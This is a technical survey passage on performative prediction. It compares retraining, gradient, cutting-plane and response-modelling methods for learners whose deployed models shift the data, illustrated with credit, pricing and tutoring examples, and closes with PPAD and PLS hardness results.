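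The published estimate from earlier, with ε = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, shows why so few deployments are enough. Early samples can be small because later rounds shrink the errors they cause. If the learner retrains fully, starts with 47 people and doubles the sample each round, then after eight rounds the starting distance of 10 has shrunk to 0.04 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 0.09. REGD reaches similar accuracy in 20 rounds with η = 0.5, a first sample of 12 people and samples that grow by a third each round.

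| Schedule for a typical distance of 0.1 | People | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deploy with shrinking steps | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| REGD with growing samples | 11,000 | 20 |
| Full retraining with growing samples | 12,000 | 8 |

So a learner can take one gradient step per deployment without needing thousands of deployments. Greedy deploy needs so many because it samples only one person per step. But this example is unusually favourable to REGD because its loss has the same curvature everywhere. When κ is large, a gradient step makes little progress in the flattest directions however many people the learner samples, and full retraining needs far fewer deployments. In the credit simulations, the plot of RRM covers only about 60 rounds, compared with 3,000 for RGD.

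The learner also has to choose how fast to grow its samples. The schedules above rely on knowing that ε is 0.5. A bank that doesn't know ε might grow its samples too fast and use more people than it needs, or too slowly and use more deployments than it needs.

### Reusing earlier data

Most of these methods discard each batch after a round or two, although the bank has already collected it. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* studies full retraining on a weighted combination of the datasets from all earlier rounds, with weights that sum to 1. Combining the datasets changes the path retraining takes but leaves the stable models the same.

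Its clearest positive result uses a different version of the framework, which measures the response by changes in predictions instead of changes in parameters. For some problems in that setting, averaging the two latest datasets raises the limit on the ratio that corresponds to ρ from 1 to 2/√3, or about 1.155. The proof also covers averages of more datasets, but using two gives the best limit so far.

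Whether averaging helps depends on the direction of the response. Let the data in the published-estimate problem have mean 10 + bθ, and let the learner fit the average of the last two datasets. Some algebra gives the number of rounds needed, in the long run, to shrink the error a hundredfold:

| b | Latest data only | Average of last two |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 44 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 66 |

With b = −0.9, retraining overshoots the stable estimate, and the older data dampen the swings. With b = −1.5, full retraining on the latest data diverges, but averaging in the older data makes it converge. With b = 0.9, the estimates approach the stable one from one side, and the older data slow them down.

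In the paper's credit-scoring experiment, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by people's response, especially in early rounds. Each additional dataset helped less, while time per round and memory use grew in proportion to the number of datasets.

The paper also proves that, under the original assumptions, there is a problem for which no weighting of old datasets can shrink the error faster than on the order of (ρ/2)ᵗ after t rounds. In this problem, the learner starts with every parameter at zero, and each deployment reveals information about only one further parameter. Old datasets contain no information about parameters the learner hasn't reached, so reweighting those datasets doesn't help.

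This construction implies a stronger limit than the theorem states. Each parameter's stable value is ρ/(2 − ρ) times the previous one's, so the error from the unreached parameters shrinks only by that factor per round. For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.82, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 23 rounds, while ordinary retraining is guaranteed to achieve it in 44. So at this ρ, reusing data could at most roughly halve the number of deployments in the worst case.

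### Cutting planes

The methods so far update the current model step by step, so they slow down as ρ approaches 1. Farina and Perdomo's cutting-plane method instead keeps a region of candidate models and repeatedly cuts part of it away. From here on, δ is how much lower another model's average loss could have been on the data that the returned model produces.

In each round, the method

1. picks a model near the centre of the remaining region;
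2. deploys it, if it is an allowed model, and collects n people's responses;
3. averages the loss gradient over these people, as REGD does;
4. discards the part of the region on the side where the gradient points uphill.

With one parameter this is bisection. For the published estimate with ε = 0.5 and a region from 0 to 100, the learner first deploys 50. The data have mean 35, so the gradient is 50 − 35 = 15 and the learner discards everything above 50. It then deploys 25, finds a mean of 22.5 and discards everything above 25. At 12.5 the mean is 16.25, so the gradient is negative and the learner discards everything below 12.5. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so there is no step size to choose.

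Each cut removes at least a fixed share of the region's volume, so for a model with d parameters, on the order of d log(1/δ) rounds are enough, up to a logarithm of d and of constants such as the size of the region. The last model need not be stable, because the cuts come from different datasets. The method therefore ends by calculating weights for the deployed models, which requires no more deployments. Choosing among the models at random with these weights gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have improved on it. The method works for any convex loss and any distribution map.

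Each round needs a sample on the order of 1/δ² people, or 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex, so d rounds need about d/δ² or d/δ people in total. The constants are substantial. Suppose that γ is 1, no gradient is longer than 1, and the method runs for 100 rounds and should reach δ = 0.01 with 95% probability. The proof then requires about 10,000 people per round, or a million in total.

Greedy gradient descent needs far fewer people than the cutting-plane method. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that with a strongly convex loss, the models from T greedy steps form a mixture with a gap of at most G²(1 + log T)/(2γT), where G is the maximum gradient length. The same bound holds for retraining on all past data, with one new person per deployment. For G = γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, about 340 people and 340 deployments are enough. This guarantee is weaker because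 it holds only on average over repeated runs, and the paper's high-probability bound shrinks only as 1/√T. Even so, the cutting-plane method clearly needs more people to keep the number of deployments low.

Farina and Perdomo also prove that the number of deployments is close to the minimum when δ is below about 1/d. They start with the problem of finding the lowest point of an unknown convex function when each query returns the function's value and slope at one point. They then construct a distribution map for which deploying θ reveals exactly this information at θ. A learner that finds a stable mixture has also found an approximate lowest point, which earlier work shows takes on the order of d log(1/δ) queries. More samples can't replace deployments here, because everyone responds to a given model in exactly the same way.

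The loss in this lower bound's construction has no curvature, so the bound doesn't rule out the log(1/δ)/(1 − ρ) deployments of Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, which don't depend on d. Farina and Perdomo say their method uses "exponentially fewer model deployments than prior approaches", which is true of approaches that place no restriction on the response. For ρ below 1, a logarithmic number was already possible in 2020. Constants aside, a bank whose model has ten parameters would need fewer deployments with growing samples if ρ = 0.5, since 1/(1 − ρ) is only 2. With ρ = 0.99 it is 100, and cutting planes would need fewer. A number of deployments proportional to d isn't feasible for a model with a million parameters.

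The number of deployments also doesn't measure how much harm each one may do. REGD starts from the model the bank already uses and changes it a little at a time. The cutting-plane method starts near the centre of the whole region, so its early models may make poor decisions about real applicants.

The table gives orders of magnitude, omitting constants and factors logarithmic in the number of people. For a strongly convex loss, a loss gap of δ corresponds to a distance on the order of √δ, so needing 1/δ people to reach a loss gap of δ is comparable to needing 1/δ² people to reach a distance of δ.

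| Method and source | Conditions | δ is a | People in total | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGD, Perdomo and colleagues | Strongly convex loss, ε below the 2020 limit | distance | (1/(εδ))^m per round | log(1/δ) |
| Greedy deploy, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Strongly convex loss, ρ < 1 | distance | 1/δ² | 1/δ² |
| Lazy deploy, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Strongly convex loss, ρ < 1 | distance | (1/δ)^(2+2/α) | (1/δ)^(2/α) |
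| Approximate full retraining, Drusvyatskiy and Xiao | Strongly convex loss, ρ < 1 | distance | 1/δ² | log(1/δ)/(1 − ρ) |
| Greedy steps or retraining on all past data, returning a mixture, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* | Strongly convex loss, any response | loss gap | 1/δ | 1/δ, up to a logarithm |
| Cutting planes, returning a mixture, Farina and Perdomo | Convex loss, any response | loss gap | d/δ², or d/δ if strongly convex | d log(1/δ), up to a logarithm of d |

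## Is the stable model a good one, and can the learner do better?

Retraining and REGD are meant to find a stable model, which may not be the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart the stable and optimal models can be. This limit is useful when people respond weakly to the model, but it may be too loose to rule anything out when they respond strongly, and the stable model can then be very bad. Several researchers have therefore developed methods for finding the optimal model, most of which require the learner to estimate or assume how people respond.

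### How far apart can the two models be?

The bound needs a constant L that limits how fast the loss changes with the data. If an example moves by one unit, the loss of any given model on it changes by at most L. If the loss is also strongly convex with curvature γ, then

‖θ_opt − θ_stable‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ

To see why, let r be the distance between the two models.

1. On the data from the stable model, the stable model has the lowest loss. By strong convexity, the optimal model's loss on these data is higher by at least γr²/2.
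2. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εr. This can lower the optimal model's loss by at most Lεr.
3. After people have responded, the optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's. The reduction of at most Lεr must therefore make up for the excess of at least γr²/2, so r is at most 2Lε/γ.

These steps also limit how far the stable model's performative risk can exceed the lowest the bank could achieve. The gap is at most Lεr − γr²/2, which is no more than L²ε²/(2γ) for any r. Halving the sensitivity cuts this limit to a quarter, so the stable model is nearly optimal when people respond weakly. Perdomo and colleagues state a looser limit that also depends on how fast the loss changes with the parameters.

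For the biased coin, with forecasts restricted to valid probabilities, L is 1 and γ is 2. The bound on the distance is then 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.133. The bound on the gap in performative risk is 0.016, and the actual gap is 0.009.

The bound is uninformative if L is infinite or if 2Lε/γ is larger than the greatest distance between two allowed models. In the published-estimate example, L is infinite because the squared loss grows faster and faster as z moves away from θ, so the bound doesn't help even though the stable and optimal estimates are the same. Miller and colleagues ran the credit simulator with γ = 0.002 and weight vectors no longer than 10, which makes L at most 10. At ε = 0.0001, the stable and optimal models are therefore at most 1 apart. At ε = 100, the bound is a million, although no two allowed models are more than 20 apart.

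### How bad can a stable model be?

Miller and colleagues proved that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all allowed models, even when retraining is guaranteed to converge to it. Their example can be read as a firm choosing how heavily to promote a product. The level of promotion is θ, between 0 and 10, and demand is z. The firm earns zθ and pays θ²/2 for promotion, so its loss is θ²/2 − zθ. Promotion creates demand, with z = 0.75θ. Here β = γ = 1, so ρ is 0.75 and full retraining converges.

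| Promotion θ | Resulting demand | Performative risk | Best θ on these data | Loss that retraining appears to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | −25 | 7.5 | −28.1 |
| 7.5 | 5.63 | −14.1 | 5.63 | −15.8 |
| 5.63 | 4.22 | −7.9 | 4.22 | −8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every round, the firm could do better on current demand by promoting less. But when it promotes less, demand falls and the firm ends up worse off than before. Retraining continues until the firm stops promoting the product, which is the worst choice available, and gradient steps lead to the same result. If θ could go up to 100, the gap between the stable and optimal models would be 2,500 instead of 25, so the gap has no general limit. The 2020 bound on the distance between the two models is 15 here, which is wider than the allowed range, so it rules nothing out.

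The same thing happens in this example whenever ρ is between ½ and 1, so convergence is not evidence that the resulting model is good.

Stability may also fail to distinguish between models at all. In another of their examples, a feature x is positive, the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean θx, and the model predicts that mean exactly. Every θ is stable because deploying the model makes its predictions correct on average. But the spread of outcomes grows with θ, so the performative risk grows with θ² and only θ = 0 is optimal.

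### When is performative risk convex?

If the learner could compute the full gradient of the performative risk, it could use ordinary gradient descent to look for the optimal model. This is sure to work if the performative risk is convex, since every point where the gradient is zero is then a minimum. A convex loss doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk. In the promotion example, the loss is strongly convex, but the performative risk is −θ²/4, which is concave.

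Miller and colleagues found a sufficient condition that combines ρ ≤ ½ with a property of the distribution map that they call mixture dominance. Mixture dominance means that the expected loss of any fixed model is a convex function of the parameters that the bank deploys. So if the bank deploys the average of two models, the fixed model's expected loss on the resulting data is no higher than the average of its expected losses on the data from each model separately.

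The factor of ½ comes from adding up the sources of curvature. With a single parameter, the second derivative of the performative risk is a sum of three parts:

- The change in predictions on fixed data contributes at least γ.
- The change in data for fixed predictions contributes at least zero, by mixture dominance.
- The interaction between the two contributes at least −2εβ, because it appears twice in the second derivative.

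The total is at least γ − 2εβ, which is nonnegative when ρ ≤ ½. The interaction counts only once in the convergence condition for retraining, so the corresponding expression there is γ − εβ. The promotion example satisfies mixture dominance and becomes concave as soon as ρ exceeds ½, so the threshold can't be raised in general.

For some distribution maps, the performative risk can be convex even when people respond strongly to the model. In a location-scale family, the deployed model shifts or stretches a fixed distribution by amounts that depend linearly on θ. Such families satisfy mixture dominance if the loss is convex in the data, and a loss that is strongly convex in the data adds further curvature. For example, in the published-estimate problem with mean 10 + bθ, the performative risk is ½(10 + (b − 1)θ)² plus a constant, which is convex for every b. With b = 1.5, both retraining and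 RGD move away from the stable estimate of −20. Gradient descent on the performative risk would reach that estimate, because it is also the optimal one.

The stable and optimal models can differ even when the loss is convex. Suppose the learner publishes an estimate θ of z, which always has mean 10 but has standard deviation 0.5θ. If the loss is half the squared error, the best fit to any fixed distribution is its mean, so retraining settles on 10, where the performative risk is 12.5. The optimal estimate is 8, which is 2 below the mean but makes z less variable, reducing the performative risk to 10.

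### Estimating the term that REGD omits

Izzo and colleagues introduced performative gradient descent (PerfGD), which estimates the effect of people's response by comparing several deployments. They assume that the data distribution has a known form, such as a normal distribution with a known spread, and that it depends on the model through a quantity f(θ), such as the mean, that the learner can estimate from a sample.

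1. Take several ordinary REGD steps, estimating f after each deployment.
2. Deploy the current model, collect a sample and estimate f again.
3. Average the loss gradient over the sample, as in REGD.
4. Compare recent changes in f with the changes in θ that caused them, to estimate the slope of f.
5. Use this slope and the known form of the distribution to calculate the omitted term. Add it to the average from step 3, take a gradient step and return to step 2.

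Step 4 needs at least as many earlier deployments as there are parameters.

Suppose, for example, that demand z for a product averages 10 − θ at price θ, and the loss is −θz, the negative of revenue. REGD treats demand as fixed, so it raises the price while average demand is positive. It stops at a price of 10, where average demand and average revenue are both zero. This price is stable because, if average demand stayed at zero, no other price would earn anything on average.

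PerfGD might start with prices of 2 and 2.8, which lead to demand of 8 and 7.2. The slope of demand is therefore −0.8/0.8 = −1. At 2.8, raising the price increases revenue by 7.2 per unit of price from existing demand but loses 2.8 through lower demand, a net gain of 4.4. The net gain falls to zero at a price of 5, where revenue peaks at 25.

Sampling noise is harder to handle than in REGD. If each estimate of demand has a standard error of 1 and two prices differ by only 0.1, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 14. Very small steps therefore make the slope unreliable, but large steps miss any curvature in f. The convergence theorem of Izzo and colleagues balances these two errors, but its main version covers only a single parameter, normally distributed data and a convex performative risk.

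In their main experiments, Izzo and colleagues compared PerfGD with RGD on three simulated problems. PerfGD found the optimal prices for five products, while RGD converged to stable prices with lower revenue. On a spam-filtering problem where spammers adjusted their emails, PerfGD's performative risk was about 9% lower than RGD's. On a regression problem, it was less than a tenth of RGD's. They chose response rules that fit PerfGD's assumptions, so the results show how much it can gain when those assumptions hold.

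### Learning the response first

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first learns how people respond and then chooses a model. They work it out for location families, where people's data are z = z₀ + Mθ. Here z₀ is what the data would be without any response, and M is an unknown matrix of response strengths.

In the first stage, the learner deploys n randomly chosen models and observes one example under each. It estimates M by linearly regressing the data on the deployed parameters. It then deploys the model with all parameters at zero and collects n more examples, which show the population without any response. In the second stage, the learner simulates the data that any θ would produce, without deploying it, by adding its estimate of Mθ to each of the second n examples. It then looks for the θ with the lowest average simulated loss.

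Let δ be the gap in performative risk that the learner will accept, and d the number of parameters. The two-stage method needs on the order of d/δ people if the data have about as many dimensions as the model. Derivative-free methods, which use only the loss of randomly perturbed models, need about d²/δ². Ignoring constants, for d = 10 and δ = 0.01 the two-stage method needs 1,000 people and derivative-free methods need a million. However, the first stage as described needs a new deployment for every person, so a bank would have to score real applicants with random formulas.

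Miller and colleagues compared the two-stage method, a derivative-free method, and greedy and lazy deploy, running each 50 times. One test was a linear regression with 20 parameters in which the outcome shifted with the model. With ε = 0.01, greedy and lazy deploy reached stable models that were almost optimal. With ε = 100, they made no progress, while the two-stage method performed about as well as it had with ε = 0.01.

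The other test used the credit simulator. The two-stage method needed only a few thousand samples, whereas at ε = 0.0001 the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. At ε = 100, the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate than at ε = 0.0001, and greedy and lazy deploy hardly improved after 10,000 samples.

The two-stage method was also clearly more accurate than greedy and lazy deploy at ε = 0.0001, probably because those two methods had not yet reached the stable model. The step sizes that theory recommends are very small for this simulator. Miller and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that stable models are much worse than optimal ones even under a weak response. This is unlikely, because the limit derived earlier, with L = 10, γ = 0.002 and ε = 0.0001, puts the gap in performative risk between the stable and optimal models at no more than 0.00025.

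### Searching without a response model

A learner that assumes no form for the response can search among models directly. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler learns what a slot machine pays only by playing it. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures success by regret, the total excess performative risk of all the models deployed. Regret includes the harm done during the search as well as the quality of the final model.

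The learner has an advantage over the gambler because it sees a whole sample of data after each deployment and, knowing the loss function, can calculate how any other model would do on that sample. The other model's true performative risk can differ from this figure by at most Lε times the distance between the two models. If the lowest risk this bound allows is still higher than the risk a deployed model has already achieved, the learner can discard the other model without trying it.

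In the pricing example, suppose the learner knows only that demand changes by at most 1 when the price changes by 1. It tries a price of 4 and finds an average demand of 6, for a revenue of 24. At a price of 3, demand could be at most 7 and revenue at most 21, so the learner can rule out that price. The same reasoning rules out every price below 4 after a single deployment. The learner can't yet rule out higher prices, because it doesn't know that demand falls as the price rises.

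Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that this approach finds nearly optimal models without assuming that the performative risk is convex. The loss can even change abruptly as the parameters change. The learner does need an upper limit on ε, however, and the worst-case cost is enormous. After T deployments, the guaranteed gap in performative risk is on the order of

T^(−1/(d+2)) (Lε)^(d/(d+2))

In this formula, d is at most the number of parameters, and it is smaller if few models are close to optimal. With d = 10 and Lε = 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take about 10¹² deployments, ignoring constants. The method is therefore practical only for models with very few parameters or for very weak responses.

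### Using a response model that may be wrong

Any assumed form of response is a simplification. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, analyse what happens when it is wrong. Their protocol generalises the two-stage method:

1. Deploy a varied set of models and record the data that each produces.
2. Choose a family of possible response rules and find the rule that best fits these records.
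3. Calculate the model that would be optimal if this rule were correct, without further deployments.

The performative risk of the chosen model exceeds the minimum by at most twice the sum of two errors. The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the true performative risk and the risk under the best rule in the family. The statistical error comes from fitting the rule to a finite sample. The factor of two arises because the fitted rule can underestimate the risk of the chosen model and overestimate the risk of the optimal one.

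Lin and Zrnic illustrate this with a coin whose probability of landing on 1 is quadratic in the forecast θ. Suppose this probability is 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ². The learner wrongly assumes that it is 0.5 + bθ and tries forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With enough data, its estimate of b approaches 0.25. The comparison below uses this estimate and squared loss.

| Forecast | θ | Performative risk |
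|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| Optimal under the wrong response model | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| Truly optimal | 1 | 0.200 |

The wrong response model produces a forecast far from the optimal one, but that forecast still has lower risk than the stable one. The model's misspecification error is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.1. The actual excess risk is 0.019.

The statistical error in fitting a response model shrinks roughly as 1/√n for many common families of models, however complicated the performative risk is. With a million samples, it is about 0.001, compared with about 0.3 for bandit search over ten parameters. A response model can therefore be considerably wrong and still be the better choice.

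More data can't remove the misspecification error, though. Suppose 95% of people respond as the model assumes, the other 5% behave arbitrarily, and the loss is never more than 1. The guarantee still allows an excess risk of up to 0.2, which may be too high for the guarantee to be useful.

### Assuming more about people

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) studies the special case where only outcomes respond to predictions, and assumes that each prediction affects only the person it is about. Under these assumptions, if we know each person's chance of the outcome under every possible prediction, we can choose the best prediction for each person separately, for any loss function.

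For example, suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating, or 80% with tutoring, and a school tutors everyone it labels at risk. If the loss counts wrong labels, "at risk" is wrong 80% of the time and "safe" is wrong 40% of the time, so the best label is "safe" and the student gets no tutoring. If the loss counts students who fail to graduate, the best label is "at risk". The chances of graduating don't depend on the loss, so a school that has learned them can change its objective without learning them again. The paper develops this idea as performative omniprediction, which uses one predictor to make good decisions for many losses. A school may not be able to learn these chances, and would usually need to see similar students under different labels to do so.

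In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) train a classifier by differentiating through people's assumed best responses. They smooth the jump between rejection and acceptance so that the response has a derivative, and minimise the loss on the features people would have after responding. In the credit simulator, a learner could do this just by replacing x in the loss with the response, x − εθ, so that the derivative with respect to θ includes the effect of the response.

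This approach can use data from before any deployment, so it needs no experiments on real applicants. But the bank must know how hard it is for people to change their features and how much they know about the classifier. If the bank assumes ε = 0.5 when the true value is 0.25, it will overestimate the response by a factor of two, and it can't detect the mistake from the old data.

### What a wrong response model costs

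Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, tested how several of these methods cope with a wrong response model. They also proposed a method that doesn't need one. At each step, their learner

1. deploys the current model, and then a slightly changed version for each parameter, to measure how the response affects the loss;
2. combines these measurements with the known loss to predict the performative risk of nearby models;
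3. deploys the model with roughly the lowest predicted risk within a certain distance, called the trust region;
4. keeps this model if the actual improvement is close enough to the prediction, and otherwise returns to the previous model and shrinks the region.

The comparison in step 4 keeps the learner from relying on a bad prediction for long. A model with d parameters needs d + 2 deployments per step, and some of these expose people to models that the learner then rejects.

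Du and colleagues simulated responses on two real datasets, one on credit and one on income, and gave every method the same total number of samples. When everyone followed the same linear rule, PerfGD and the two-stage method did better than the trust-region method because their assumptions were correct. The researchers then split the population into two groups that responded in opposite directions, testing both linear and nonlinear responses. In these tests, the trust-region method did best on both datasets, while the methods with response models stalled or got worse. In the linear version, the two-stage method ended up further from its goal than it had started.

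For example, suppose half of the applicants raise a feature by 1 and the other half lower it by 1. The average doesn't change, so a learner whose response model fits a single shift for everyone would estimate that shift as zero, even though every applicant responded.

These results measure the length of the gradient of the performative risk, which shows how close a model is to a flat point. If the risk isn't convex, a flat point may not be optimal. Du and colleagues also chose settings in which people's response to the model accounted for nearly all of the gradient, so modelling that response correctly matters more in these results than it would where people respond weakly.

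| Method | What the learner must assume or know | What it must deploy |
|---|---|---|
| PerfGD, Izzo and colleagues | The form of the data distribution | Successive models, at least one per parameter before the correction starts |
| Two-stage method, Miller and colleagues | The data shift linearly with the parameters | Many random models and the zero model |
| Bandit search, Jagadeesan and colleagues | Upper limits on ε and L | Up to exponentially many models in the number of parameters |
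| Plug-in method, Lin and Zrnic | A family of response rules that is roughly right | A varied set of models |
| Differentiating through responses, Levanon and Rosenfeld | People's costs and knowledge of the classifier | Nothing before the final model |
| Trust region, Du and colleagues | Smooth performative risk | d + 2 models per step |

A response model is most attractive when deployments are scarce and the bank can test its predictions. For instance, the bank could predict the data that a new model will produce, deploy that model to a small group, and compare the prediction with the actual data. If the bank compared whole distributions and not just averages, the trial would catch the case where the groups move in opposite directions. It would be less informative if people in the trial responded differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds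 for this problem in *Performative Learning Theory*. In their worst case, the people in the sample behave as the model predicts and the rest of the population does the opposite.

### Is the optimal model the right goal?

Researchers disagree about whether a learner should aim for the optimal model. A stable model has a practical advantage because the bank can verify from its own data that the model is stable, then stop retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that the usual ways of finding a stable model require only retraining. With squared loss and a flexible enough model, a stable model's predictions also match the average outcomes that follow from them, so the people who rely on them aren't systematically misled.

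Miller and colleagues object that low loss on data the model helped generate is a poor goal, and that retraining can't account for social aims. Suppose a bank adds to its loss function a penalty for each default. In a fixed batch of data, the number of defaults is the same whichever model the bank fits, so the penalty has no effect on retraining. It does affect the performative risk, because a different model may lead to fewer defaults.

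In the published-estimate problem with mean 10 + 0.5θ, an estimate of 20 is both stable and optimal. Now suppose that society would prefer z to stay near 10, and we add ½(z − 10)² to the loss. Retraining still leads to 20, but the optimal estimate is now 10, which lowers the true average to 15. Publishing 10 instead of 20 halves the total loss, excluding the constant contribution from the spread of z, but the learner knows that this estimate is 5 too low.

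Critics of optimality worry that a firm could use this same ability to change outcomes for its own benefit. *Performative Power* points out that even a firm whose only objective is accuracy can gain by steering people. For example, the school that minimises wrong labels withholds tutoring because tutoring would make its labels less accurate. This is an argument against using prediction error as the only objective, and it does not apply to a school that minimises the number of students who fail to graduate.

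A stable model influences people too. The firm that retrained until it stopped promoting its product also eliminated demand, though unintentionally. If the loss includes what matters to the people affected, the optimal model is the better goal, provided the learner can estimate their response well enough. If the loss measures only the learner's own errors, aiming for a stable model at least doesn't reward the learner for making people more predictable, though the model can still harm them.

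## What can be done when responses are strong or abrupt?

When responses are abrupt, a stable model may not exist. In the earlier example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome z flips from 1 to 0 when the prediction θ rises above ½, and full retraining with squared loss alternates between 0 and 1. Gradient steps don't settle either. With a step size of 0.05, they go from 0.5 to 0.55, 0.495, 0.546 and 0.491, moving back and forth across ½.

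A continuous response would restore the stable model. Suppose the outcome falls steadily from 1 to 0 as θ rises from 0.45 to 0.55. At θ = ½ the outcome is also ½, so ½ is stable. The response is still strong (ρ = 10), and full retraining still ends up alternating between 0 and 1 unless it starts at exactly ½. But a learner could find ½ by bisection, moving θ up when the outcome is higher than θ and down when it is lower. With many parameters there is no such simple rule, and finding a stable model can become infeasible.

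### Stable models and Nash equilibria

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game. In a Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy, possibly random, and no player can gain by changing theirs alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has one. *Elusive equilibria*, in the mathematics magazine Plus, explains that his proof doesn't show how to find it. The proof relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that certain continuous functions must map some point to itself, and nobody knows an efficient way to find that point.

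Problems of this kind belong to a class called PPAD. We can picture each one as a network of one-way streets where each junction has at most one street in and one street out. We know one junction with a street out but none in. If we follow the streets from there, we can never return to a junction we have already passed, so we must eventually reach a dead end, which gives a solution. But the route may be extremely long, because a network whose junctions are labelled with 100 binary digits can have about 10³⁰ junctions.

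Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class PPAD. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Turning a game into a prediction problem

Anagnostides and colleagues' proof turns games into prediction problems. In the game, each of d players chooses between action 0 and action 1. Player i picks action 1 with probability θ_i, and action 1 costs that player c_i(θ) more than action 0. The function c_i is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus a multiple of each probability. In equilibrium, θ_i is 0 if c_i is positive, 1 if c_i is negative, and any value from 0 to 1 if c_i is zero.

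Now let the same numbers θ_i be the parameters of a model. The loss is ½‖θ − z‖², and deploying θ produces the data

z = θ − s·c(θ)

where s is a small positive number. The gradient of the loss at θ is θ − z, which equals s·c(θ). A model is therefore stable exactly when θ_i is 0 wherever c_i is positive and 1 wherever c_i is negative. These are the conditions for an equilibrium, so any algorithm that finds stable models also finds equilibria.

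In matching pennies, a simple case, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. If θ_1 and θ_2 are the probabilities of heads, we can take c_1 = ½ − θ_2 and c_2 = θ_1 − ½. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half of the time. With s = 0.5, full retraining from (0.6, 0.5) gives (0.6, 0.45), (0.575, 0.4) and (0.525, 0.363). The model circles the equilibrium and gets 12% further away each round until it reaches the edge of the allowed set. Gradient steps also spiral outwards, however small they are. Here each parameter shifts the data that the other is fitted to, and the response doesn't directly oppose or reinforce either parameter.

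### How suddenly the problem becomes hard

In the hard games, the cost differences change no faster than the probabilities do, so ρ is at most 1 + s. The size of s depends on how accurate the stable model has to be. In this section, δ is an upper limit on how much any other model could lower the loss on the current data. Anagnostides and colleagues calculate this reduction from the gradient, as if the loss were linear.

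An error of δ in the prediction problem corresponds to an error of δ/s in the game, and finding an equilibrium to within about 0.0147 is PPAD-hard. The prediction problem is therefore hard when s = δ/0.0147. For example, it is hard at ρ = 1.07 when δ is 0.001, and at ρ = 1.007 when δ is 0.0001.

Below this level the problem quickly becomes manageable. At ρ = 1, where full retraining can alternate forever, Halpern iteration works. This method pulls each retrained model part of the way back towards the starting model, by less each round, and needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. An algorithm that Diakonikolas published in 2025 still works when ρ exceeds 1 by a small multiple of δ. The boundaries of the easy and hard ranges therefore both exceed 1 by a multiple of δ, and only the multiple differs.

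Anagnostides and colleagues also studied algorithms that can choose any model and observe exactly which model full retraining would produce from it. For some distribution maps with ρ just above 1, every such algorithm needs a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even to find a model that retraining moves by less than some fixed distance. The proof builds an arbitrary continuous function into the data, so that finding a stable model requires finding the function's fixed point. Each retraining reveals the function's value at only one point.

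The responses in that proof are nonlinear. If the response is affine, as in the games, a learner with very large samples could work out the whole distribution map from d + 1 deployments, and only computing a stable model would remain hard. The optimal model would then be easy to compute, because the performative risk in these problems is ½s²‖c(θ)‖² plus a constant, which is convex, so a stable model can be harder to find than an optimal one.

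These worst-case results imply only that, if PPAD problems really are hard, no fast method can succeed on every problem with ρ above 1. Full retraining still converged in the credit simulations, where ρ was in the thousands.

### Local optima in strategic classification

Optimal models can also be hard to find. When Hardt and colleagues introduced strategic classification, they showed that finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general. People often deal with NP-hard problems by local search, making small improvements until none is left. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when each step changes the decision for one set of features, finding a classifier that no single change would improve is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems in which a sequence of improvements must eventually end, but may be exponentially long.

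The proof starts from a network with weighted links. The task is to split the nodes into two groups so that moving any one node to the other group would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. To turn this into strategic classification, the proof uses unqualified applicants for every node and qualified applicants for every link. A link's applicants can get in only by imitating the applicants at one of its two ends. The Jury can't accept the link's applicants as they are, because a larger number of unqualified people would then imitate them.

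Suppose a link of weight w adds 2w qualified applicants, plus w unqualified ones at each end. If the Jury accepts one end, it gains 2w correct decisions and loses w. If it accepts both ends, the two cancel out. The Jury's total net gain therefore equals the weight of the links between accepted and rejected nodes, and a locally best classifier gives a locally best split.

Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding stable models is PPAD-hard in a version of strategic classification where the Jury also influences how hard it is for people to change, for example through audits. They left open whether the problem is also hard in ordinary strategic classification, and they suspect it may be easier.

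### Do the hardness assumptions still stand?

The exponential limit on retraining does not depend on any unproved assumption. The other two results matter only if PPAD and PLS problems have no fast algorithms, which nobody has proved. Proving this would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it could, PPAD and PLS problems would have fast algorithms too. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

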